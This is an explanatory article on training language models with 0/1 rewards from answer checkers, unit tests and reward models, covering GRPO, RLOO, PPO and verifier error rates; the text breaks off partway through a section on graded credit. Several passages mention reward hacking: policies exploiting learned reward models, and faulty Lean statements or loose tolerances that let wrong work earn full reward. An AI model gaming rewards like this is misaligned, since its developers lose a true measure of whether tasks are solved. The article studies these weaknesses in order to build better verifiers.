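# Rewards between 0 and 1 for language-model reasoning: answer checkers, unit tests, reward models and their effect on reinforcement learning

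## How does a score between 0 and 1 train a language model?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for making language models better at reasoning. A model that has already learned to produce text attempts a problem, and a check scores the result, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A training algorithm then adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Nobody needs to write out a worked solution for the model to copy. RLVR is usually applied to mathematics and programming because results there are easy to check. A program can compare a final number with an answer key, or run a piece of code to see whether it does what it should. Other scores, including grades from a second language model, can be used in the same way, and these often fall between 0 and 1.

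### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For any prompt, the policy gives a probability distribution over all possible responses. Training repeats one cycle many times.

1. The training program draws a prompt, such as a competition problem, from a fixed collection.
2. The policy generates several complete responses. Each one is an attempt (papers often say "rollout"), and the G attempts at the same prompt form a group. Sampling is random, so the attempts differ in method and often in their answers.
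3. A verifier scores every attempt. The word covers anything that scores an attempt for correctness, whether a program or a model.
4. The training algorithm turns these scores, the rewards, into a small change in the policy's parameters.
5. The altered policy makes the next set of attempts.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the scoring by asking a model for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model reasons in ordinary text and puts its final answer in a box, a simple pattern match extracts it, and the reward is 1 if it equals 77. The reasoning steps are not scored.

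A model can improve substantially from a single score per attempt, even though that score carries little information. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model named R1-Zero, which received no worked solutions during this training. Each update used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. An attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes), and this limit was later raised to 65,536. The reward for each attempt combined a score for correctness with an equally weighted score for following a prescribed format. Over 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

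The score can come from several sources. An answer checker is a rule-based program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer. Unit tests run a generated program on known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A reward model is a language model trained, usually on examples of better and worse responses, to output a numerical score. A judge is a language model that gives a verdict on a response, often against a written list of criteria. Where no trusted answer exists, developers can take the score from the policy itself, for instance by rewarding attempts that agree with the majority of the group.

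### What the average reward measures

A binary reward has only two values, normally 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one. The success probability p is the chance that one attempt by the current policy at a given prompt is correct. If the verifier makes no mistakes, the average reward for that prompt is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard training objective, the expected reward averaged over prompts. With an error-free binary reward, this objective is the average of p over prompts, so training pushes up the share of correct attempts, which is what the developer wants.

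With other rewards, the average reward can differ from the probability of success. Li and colleagues also study the pass-rate reward, which is the fraction of unit tests that a program passes. If every program a policy writes passes nine out of ten tests, the policy earns an average reward of 0.9, but its success probability is 0 because none of them passes every test.

Verifiers make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct attempt that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) review of 58 studies of verifier error, gives the example of a checker that compares strings and so treats "0.5" as different from "1/2". With such errors, the average binary reward is the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt, which need not equal the true success rate p. Suppose that p is 0.25 and that the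 verifier rejects 10% of correct attempts and accepts 5% of wrong ones. The average reward is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.2625. This is close to p, but one in seven of the accepted attempts is wrong, and training reinforces those too. Gupta and Joshi add that the meaning of "correct" is a choice. If the developer cares about valid reasoning, a right answer reached through faulty steps is also a false positive.

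### From reward to update

A verifier gives no hint of how an attempt should change. It returns 0 or 1, and no calculus applies to an answer key or a test suite. The policy gradient gets round this by differentiating the policy's own probabilities and using the reward only as a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \right]$$

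Here x is the prompt, y an attempt, r its reward, θ the policy's parameters and π the probability the policy gives to y. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π makes y more likely, and multiplying by r sets the size of the move.

The formula has a short derivation when the reward is binary. The success probability p is the sum of the probabilities of all correct responses, so raising p means raising that sum. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Sampling from the policy already draws each response in proportion to its probability, so an average over a handful of attempts estimates the gradient over all possible responses. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the single reward applies to every token, including those in useless steps.

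In this raw form, a 0/1 reward makes every correct attempt more likely, while wrong attempts contribute nothing to the update. The gradient estimate is right on average but noisy, and Lambert notes that the noise is worse when rewards are either 0 or 1 than when they lie close together. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward for the prompt. This leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the attempt being scored, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, so an equal push on every response cancels out.

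An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the baseline. Training makes the attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero. If the baseline equals p and p is 0.9, a correct attempt has an advantage of 0.1 and a wrong one has −0.9. If p is 0.1, a correct attempt has an advantage of 0.9 and a wrong one has −0.1, so each rare success has a larger effect than each failure.

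### Two correct attempts in eight

The algorithms in common use differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the mean reward of the group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each attempt with the mean of the others and does not divide. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied this older estimator to language models:

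$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

If two of the eight attempts in a group are correct, the rewards are two ones and six zeros. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433.

| | Each of the 2 correct attempts | Each of the 6 wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Reward minus group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO advantage | +0.86 | −0.29 |
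| GRPO advantage | +1.73 | −0.58 |

In every row except the first, the positive and negative weights cancel out. Under GRPO, for example, two correct attempts at +1.73 each offset six wrong ones at −0.58 each. A correct attempt also counts three times as much as a wrong one, because this group has three times as many wrong attempts as correct ones.

The RLOO figures are the mean-centred ones multiplied by 8/7. Lambert shows that the two methods differ only by this factor, which is G/(G − 1) for a group of G attempts. Leaving an attempt out of its own baseline keeps the estimate unbiased, but with a fixed group size its effect on training is the same as taking a slightly larger step. GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters more, because its effect varies from prompt to prompt and gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all attempts get the same score. Some variants of GRPO omit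 this division.

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then produces no update, although it takes as much computation as any other. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that this can block learning completely. They rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no visible progress for 40 steps and then learned the task, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. The two models differ in more than their starting rate, but training also failed when Clay and colleagues first used fine-tuning to suppress the quotation, which suggests that the low starting probability was the cause.

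Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, found similar views in industry when they gathered answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks. Several wanted the model to succeed at a task in at least 2 or 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

### A learned baseline and a leash

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the older algorithm that GRPO is based on. Its baseline comes from a value function, a second network, typically as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward still to come at each point in a response. PPO can therefore give different tokens in one attempt different advantages, whereas GRPO and RLOO give every token in an attempt the same advantage. The value function takes extra memory. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models loaded at once: the policy, a reference copy, the value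 function and a reward model. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), removing the value function roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training.

The benefit of the extra network is doubtful when the only real reward comes at the end of a response. In experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, a plain policy gradient without much of PPO's machinery beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. Their rewards were graded scores from models of human preference, so the result does not settle whether the network helps with 0/1 rewards in mathematics.

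PPO also limits the size of each change. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the attempt. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\right)$$

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 1 + ε times as likely, the expression goes flat and the push on it stops, and the same happens in the other direction below 1 − ε. GRPO keeps this device. It matters only when the algorithm takes several update steps on the same attempts; Li and colleagues used each batch for a single step, so that ρ stayed at 1 and the clipping never acted.

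Over the whole training run, a separate KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before training. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It protects fluency and other abilities that the reward does not measure. The usual forms of PPO and RLOO subtract the penalty from the reward, so the number used to compute the advantage is no longer exactly 0 or 1. GRPO instead puts the penalty in a separate loss term and leaves the reward unchanged.

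Researchers have not settled how strong this penalty should be. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which weakens the restraint further. In tests for *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, lower values of β let the model drift further from the reference model, and more drift usually meant a lower average score across benchmarks. Lambert nonetheless reports that the penalty has become less common with the move to checked rewards, and that many reasoning projects switch it off.

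### More than one try

The average of p shows only part of the effect of training, so researchers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If p is known, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice p is unknown, and using an observed success rate in its place gives an estimate that is too low on average. Li and colleagues use the standard correction, which is to generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k attempts chosen at random from the n include at least one correct attempt.

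$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With two correct attempts in eight, pass@4 comes to 1 − 15/70, or 0.79, while the uncorrected expression gives 0.68.

Pass@1 and pass@k do not always improve together. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many attempts but did not improve pass@k. It concluded that training had raised the probability of correct answers the model could already produce, without improving its fundamental abilities.

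### From preferences to checks

Reinforcement learning was first used to train language models to follow human wishes. People compared pairs of responses, a reward model learned to predict which one they would prefer, and PPO trained the language model to raise the predicted score. A learned score was the natural choice because qualities such as clarity and helpfulness have no answer key. However, the language model can find text that the reward model overrates. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the later switch to programmatic checks as removing a component that could be gamed.

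Lambert calls rewarding a model for right answers close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. Projects such as STaR and TRICE were already training models on the correctness of their answers in 2022 and 2023. *DeepSeekMath* took an intermediate approach, in which a reward model trained on rule-based judgements of correctness supplied the scores for the first GRPO runs. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made reasoning models prominent.

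*Tulu 3* gave the method its name two months later. Lambert, who worked on the paper, recalls that the team first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. They changed the name because code and instruction-following tasks can have many correct responses, and a function can check these without comparing them to a single true answer. The recipe used PPO on roughly 30,000 prompts, with a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The 8-billion-parameter version improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH collection. The 70-billion-parameter version stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. Adding a reward model's scores to the checked reward made the results noisier.

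*DeepSeek-R1* followed in January 2025, with far longer training and a much larger improvement on AIME. It did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies had exploited them in large-scale training. It used them for general requests, which rules could not score, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage.

Most open reasoning models now rely on checked rewards, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026). The leading laboratories publish less about their methods, but Barber and Denain found that training on automatically graded tasks had become central to the laboratories' work too. Barber and Denain report that this training began with mathematics and code and is now spreading to office tasks such as filing reports and working with spreadsheets, and that the grader is typically a set of unit tests or a language model applying a rubric.

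## How does an answer checker decide between 0 and 1, and how often is it wrong?

For mathematics, the score usually comes from an answer checker, which returns 1 if it can establish that the policy's final answer equals the stored reference answer, and 0 otherwise. Establishing this is not trivial, because a model can write the same number in dozens of ways and the reference contains only one.

### One reference, four candidates

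The checker first has to find the answer, which may come after thousands of words of reasoning. Models usually box the final answer with `\boxed{}`, a command from LaTeX, the typesetting language they use to write formulas. The checker extracts the contents of the last box. Under a strict rule, an attempt without a box scores 0 even if its answer is right. Gupta and Joshi report that changing only the extraction method can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

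The checker then normalises both answers by rewriting them in a standard form. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes normalisation as repairing small syntax errors, unifying notation, simplifying algebra and making units consistent. If the two normalised answers match, the reward is 1.

No normaliser catches every variant, so a checker may run several comparisons, starting with the cheapest.

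1. **String.** The program tests whether the two texts are identical, character for character.
2. **Number.** If both answers convert to numbers, the program tests whether they differ by no more than a small fraction τ of the reference, that is, whether |a − a_ref| ≤ τ|a_ref|.
3. **Symbolic.** A computer algebra system such as SymPy subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero.

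A match at any stage is enough for a reward of 1. Suppose that the reference is 1/2 and τ is 0.0001.

| Candidate | String | Number | Symbolic | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no match | equal | not needed | 1 |
| 2/4 | no match | equal, if the program carries out the division | difference simplifies to 0 | 1 |
| 50% | no match | 0.5 or 50, depending on normalisation | likewise | 1 or 0 |
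| 0.49 | no match | off by 2% | difference is 0.01 | 0 |

The candidate 50% passes if the normaliser converts the percent sign to a division by 100, which gives 0.5, but fails if the normaliser deletes the sign as though it were a unit, which leaves 50.

Existing programs follow this scheme only loosely. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four configurations. Two were settings of Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face, one the default for LaTeX and the other an alternative for plain expressions. The third was a string normaliser descended from the DeepSeekMath project, and the fourth was a three-stage cascade like the one above, with the same tolerance. Default Math-Verify accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions, such as 2/4, while the plain-expression setting and the string normaliser rejected every one. The cascade should have handled these fractions, but its parser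 failed and it returned no verdict on any of them. Only 20 answers in the audit had a percent sign. Default Math-Verify accepted all 20, and the plain-expression setting and the string normaliser accepted none.

Parsing can also corrupt an answer. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that one checker tended to lose the exponent when it parsed a², which would make a² and a look the same. The project chose Math-Verify instead, comparing the answers as strings first and using the library's equivalence test as a fallback. It also had to put the reference answer in a box before parsing it, since parsing it directly could change the expression.

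### Why most errors are rejections

A correct answer has to get through extraction, parsing and at least one comparison, and a failure at any step can produce a 0. A wrong answer earns a 1 only if it matches the reference, which rarely happens by accident. Cases the programmer did not foresee therefore tend to become false negatives, where a correct answer is scored 0.

According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general-science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

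More rules would prevent some of these rejections, but each new rule can let wrong answers through. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of correct answers that a checker rejected or might reject. One is "3,14" for 3.14, written with the decimal comma common in Europe. A rule that accepts it would also turn a list containing 3 and 14 into a single number. Another is a set of solutions in a different order from the reference. A rule that ignores order would accept it, but would also accept (2,1) for the point (1,2). Whether the comma or the order matters depends on the question, but many checkers compare only the model's answer with the reference answer.

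Numerical tolerance has the same problem. Xin tested the cascade on answers that were wrong by exactly one. It rejected all of them when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when the reference was 10,000 or more, because the tolerance of one part in 10,000 is then at least 1. A policy that miscounts 10,000 objects as 10,001 would receive full reward. AIME answers never exceed 999, so testing on AIME would not reveal this fault.

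The same tolerance is too strict for a problem that Xu and colleagues quote. Two people would need 12 and 14 days to do a job alone, and the model had to find how long they need together. It gave the exact answer, 84/13 days, but the reference answer is rounded to 6.46. The two differ by about 0.00024 of the reference, more than twice the tolerance, so the cascade's numerical test would reject the exact answer.

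### How much the configuration matters

To measure false negatives without human graders, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, using rules that preserve their mathematical meaning, so any rejection of these rewrites is a checker error. The audit also included rewrites that deliberately changed the meaning and others that tested formatting conventions, and it produced 307,420 verdicts in total.

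The four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites, but Xin scored each one only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle, so these percentages cover different sets of rewrites. The right-hand column below uses Xin's counts to recalculate all four percentages over the same 31,266 rewrites.

| Configuration | Accepted, among forms it claims to handle | Accepted, among all equivalent rewrites |
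|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |
| Math-Verify, default | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| String normaliser | 95.2% | about 87% |

When the checkers are compared on equal terms, the string normaliser no longer leads the cascade, and the gap between the two Math-Verify settings grows. These two settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a developer can change a large share of verdicts with a single option. Papers rarely report which option they used.

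Changes to whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the default setting's failures. The default setting accepts the LaTeX code for 1/2, for example, but rejects it when a full stop follows. Xin concludes that the main weakness is careless text cleaning, which is easy to fix, rather than the difficulty of parsing mathematics. That conclusion depends heavily on the mix of rewrites, since about half of them altered whitespace or punctuation. The default setting rejected 37.2% of those and 37.5% of the rewrites involving sets. Which fault does more damage depends on how often a policy writes stray full stops and how often it writes sets.

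### 87,000 correct answers marked wrong

Xu and colleagues measured how many of the answers rejected by Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, were correct. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model attempted each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 of its boxed answers. Two language models reviewed these rejections, and both judged the answer correct in 87,000 cases, or 38.5%. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one error. They did not check by hand for correct answers that the two models had missed, so the true share could be higher.

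The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken. The false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, is much lower. Four attempts at each of 250,000 problems make a million, which leaves about 774,000 outside the rejected set. If the checker rightly accepted nearly all of these, it rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct answers, or about 10%. The rate would be somewhat higher if many attempts lacked a boxed answer. This estimate agrees with the acceptance rates that Gupta and Joshi report for mathematics.

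Differences in wording were the most common cause of these errors. In one case, the reference answer was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Formatting was the second most common cause and notation the third, as when a model writes k < −5 for the interval (−∞, −5). Xin's equivalent rewrites changed only mathematical form and typography, so they could not measure how often wording causes errors.

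False negatives harm training most on hard problems, where a group may contain only one or two correct attempts. Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 difficult problems, with eight attempts at each. At one early stage, Prime Verifier found no correct attempt for 50% of prompts, compared with 35% for the reviewing models. So 15% of prompts had a correct attempt but produced no update because Prime Verifier rejected every attempt. The gap narrowed later in training.

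### What a better checker buys

Xu and colleagues then built TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks every answer that Prime Verifier rejects. This adds about 6% to training time. TinyV can only change a 0 to a 1, so it can remove false negatives but can also add false positives. Gupta and Joshi point out that its false-positive rate is unreported.

The table gives accuracy after training with Prime Verifier alone and with TinyV added.

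| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

The average gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points, but most of the improvement comes from HardVerify-Math. Xu and colleagues built that benchmark from 250 questions on which Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected an answer, and they also chose training problems that had produced false negatives. Without HardVerify-Math, the average gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. But the other three benchmarks may understate the benefit, because Prime Verifier graded them and could have rejected correct answers in unusual forms.

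An easier way to avoid false negatives is to train only on problems with simple answers. Xu and colleagues tried this with 5,000 problems from another dataset, DeepScaleR. The resulting models scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, lower than the models trained on harder-to-check problems using rules alone to check answers. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed.

Chen and colleagues trained a family of verifier models called xVerify, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On a test set covering mathematics, multiple choice, short answers and classification, every version was more than 96% accurate, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify. However, Gupta and Joshi reported that xVerify beat Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a training reward.

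This may be partly because much of the accuracy gap comes from tasks Math-Verify was not designed for. It scored 53.8% on multiple choice and 29.7% on classification, but 86.7% on mathematics, where the xVerify models scored about 95% to 97%. A policy training on mathematics would therefore benefit only from this smaller improvement in accuracy.

The policy also adapts to its checker. Chen and colleagues tested the verifiers on responses from many models under eight styles of prompt, half of which did not prescribe an answer format. A policy in training, however, is usually given one format and rewarded for following it. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained against Math-Verify learned to add the box that it searches for. Once a policy does this, a strict checker and a flexible one agree on more of its attempts. When the two give the same rewards, the policy gets the same update.

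Even when the checkers disagree, the update often points in the same direction. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct and the checker misses one of them. GRPO gives the three accepted attempts an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77. Training wrongly discourages the missed attempt, but the average advantage of the four correct attempts is still +0.77, compared with +1 under a perfect checker. A more accurate checker makes a larger difference when the missed attempt is the only correct one in its group, because missing it gives all eight attempts a reward of 0 and therefore an advantage of 0, so the group's rewards don't affect the update.

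Accuracy combines false positives and false negatives in one number, although they affect training differently. A model-based verifier may recover many correct answers that were wrongly rejected, but still accept some wrong ones that the policy can learn to produce. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that specialised verifiers had the highest accuracy but still rejected some valid answers.

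### Proof checkers and the statements they check

Formal proof avoids the problem of comparing answers. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check. Its core program, the kernel, verifies that every step follows from Lean's rules. The reward is 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. The proof doesn't have to match a reference, so an unusual argument passes as long as it is valid.

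The weak point is now the formal statement. A person or a model has to translate the original problem into Lean, and the kernel checks the proof only against that translation. For example, division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, so 1/2 equals 0 unless the translator specifies a number type that includes fractions. Without that type, the kernel would accept a valid proof of a theorem about 0 instead of 1/2.

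*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used Lean benchmarks and modified copies of them. Automated checks produced 4,833 findings, but only 398 of these were mechanically certified as faults, such as statements with counterexamples. The paper also documents missing hypotheses, incorrect translations and problems that became easier when translated.

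If such statements entered a training set, their effect on the reward would depend on the fault. A missing hypothesis can make a theorem false, so no valid proof exists, every attempt scores 0 and the computation is wasted. If the hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the policy can earn a 1 by deriving the contradiction without solving the intended problem. An unsound axiom, which makes the whole system inconsistent, has the same effect on every theorem that can use it. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected parts of the benchmarks, they found that some faults had inflated the scores of theorem-proving models and others had lowered them.

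Proof checking can be used on ordinary mathematics problems if a model writes the formal statements, but translation errors remain. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates a model's answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct.

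## What do unit tests reward, and does partial credit help?

A checker grades a program by running it on unit tests. It cannot compare the program with a reference solution the way it compares 0.5 with 1/2, because two correct programs for the same problem can look completely different.

### From a program to a number

The checker extracts the code from the attempt and runs it on the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the program can reach and how much time and memory it can use. Without these limits, one endless loop could hold up training. *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each run one of six verdicts familiar from programming contests. "Accepted" counts as a pass, and the other five count as failures: wrong answer, time limit exceeded, memory limit exceeded, compile error and runtime error.

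A program must finish within a time limit to count as correct. Li and colleagues allowed three times the running time of a known solution, but never less than 10 seconds or more than 30. Fu and colleagues allowed 8 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory. A program that takes nine seconds would meet the first time limit but not the second.

Running the tests takes a lot of computation. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues counted the tests in five public collections of programming problems and found averages of 51 to 100 per problem, although half the problems in one collection, TACO, have ten tests or fewer. *MiMo* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes scoring thousands of problems in each round of training, some with hundreds of tests. Xiaomi built a separate system to run the tests in parallel so that the graphics processors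 would not sit idle.

The checker then has to turn many passes and failures into one reward. If a problem has K tests, and s_k is 1 when program y passes test k and 0 otherwise, the pass rate is

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y)$$

The pass-rate reward is the fraction of unit tests that a program passes, and the binary reward is 1 only when it passes all of them. The binary reward takes less compute because the checker can stop at the first failure.

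### Four programs, ten tests

Suppose that a group contains four programs, which pass 10, 8, 4 and 0 of ten tests.

| Tests passed | Binary reward | GRPO advantage | Pass-rate reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | +1.17 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.8 | +0.65 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.4 | −0.39 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.43 |

With binary rewards, training reinforces the correct program and discourages the other three equally. With pass rates, it also reinforces the program that fails two tests, more than half as strongly as the correct one. This may be useful if that program has the right idea and mishandles an unusual input, but it is harmful if its method can never pass those tests.

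The case for partial credit is strongest when no program is fully correct. Without the first program, the other three would all get a binary reward of 0 and the group would produce no update. Pass rates would give them advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The policy would then learn to imitate a wrong program, and the push towards it would be slightly stronger than the push towards the correct program in the table.

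GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can exaggerate very small differences in reward. If one program in a group of four passes a single test out of ten and the others pass none, its GRPO advantage is +1.73, the same as for a fully correct program among three failures under the binary reward. RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, would give it an advantage of only 0.1.

### A controlled comparison

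Li and colleagues trained models with each reward while keeping everything else the same. They used two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, and one ordinary instruction-following model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained all three with GRPO, and also trained the DeepSeek model with RLOO. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update, 16 attempts per problem and no KL penalty. The 3,521 training problems came from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, and they tested the trained models on 403 newer problems from the same collections.

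| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

On pass@1 the two rewards score almost the same, except for Qwen3-4B, where the binary reward leads by 2.2 points. On pass@16 the binary reward leads in all four rows, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. These leads amount to only a few problems. With GRPO, the DeepSeek model solved 15 test problems only after binary training and 8 only after pass-rate training, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The four rows also share the same test problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than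 agreement among four separate experiments. The table does show that partial credit brought no lasting benefit in this setting.

The pass-rate reward also did not help the policy solve problems that were otherwise out of reach, which is the main purpose of partial credit. The two versions of the DeepSeek model agreed on 97% of the training problems. Both solved 2,650 at least once, and both failed 774. The pass-rate version alone solved 45, and the binary version alone solved 52.

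Partial credit sped up early training under GRPO, but the lead disappeared as training went on. The early lead was much smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards amplifies the advantages of partly correct programs when fully correct ones are scarce, as in the example of a single passed test.

They also tried two refinements with the DeepSeek model and GRPO. One gave more weight to difficult tests and reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16, no better than the plain pass rate. The other used pass rates for the first 256 updates and binary rewards for the remaining 512, to keep the early speed without the later distraction. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as using binary rewards throughout.

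### Does a higher pass rate mean a program is closer to correct?

Li and colleagues found that 77.5% of the groups that produced an update under the pass-rate reward contained at least three different scores. This rules out the possibility that partial credit fails because programs tend to pass or fail all tests together, which would make the scores nearly binary.

They then examined whether the updates pointed towards correct programs. They took a copy of the policy from early in training and 392 problems at which every one of its 16 attempts had failed some test. For each problem, the larger model DeepSeek-R1 supplied a program that passed them all. Li and colleagues applied one small GRPO update computed from the failed attempts and measured how the probability of DeepSeek-R1's program changed:

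$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x)$$

Here θ′ stands for the parameters after the update and y_full for the correct program. The changes clustered close to zero. When the researchers added a rewritten copy of the correct program to each group, the probability of y_full rose clearly under both rewards, so the method can detect progress. However, it tracks only y_full, so it might miss an update that made a different correct program more likely.

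The total was so small because the updates from single attempts within a group largely cancelled out, with some making the correct program more likely and others making it less likely.

One problem asks for a program that replaces each entry in a grid with the product of all the other entries, modulo 12,345. One attempt multiplied everything together and then divided by each entry. It passed 84% of the tests before the numbers grew so large that it ran out of time, and it received a high advantage. Another attempt was closer to a workable solution, but it passed fewer tests because of a logical error, so training discouraged it.

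To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare each failed attempt with the correct program. They counted an attempt as helpful if a small repair could fix it, and as harmful if it used a different core method, was too slow or relied on shortcuts. In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one harmful attempt had a positive advantage while at least one helpful attempt had a negative one. In 36.5% of the 318 problems with both kinds of attempt, the best-scoring harmful attempt passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one.

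The 57.4% depends heavily on the judge and its prompt. DeepSeek-R1's prompt included each attempt's pass rate, and when Li and colleagues removed the pass rates, the figure fell to 41.9%. Across other prompt wordings and a second judge, GPT-5.4, it fell as low as 21.5%. The share of problems in which a harmful attempt outscored every helpful one varied less, from 28.8% to 37.4%. Even by the lowest figures, pass rates push the policy in the wrong direction on a substantial minority of problems.

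### Results in favour of graded credit

Other projects have reported gains from partial credit, usually in a modified form. *MiMo* adapts the scoring of the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for subtasks of different difficulty. Xiaomi had several models attempt each problem and sorted the tests into difficulty levels by how often the models passed them. Under the strict version of the reward, a program earns the points for a level only if it passes every test at that level and at all easier levels. Under the soft version, a program earns an equal share of a level's points for each test it passes at that level.

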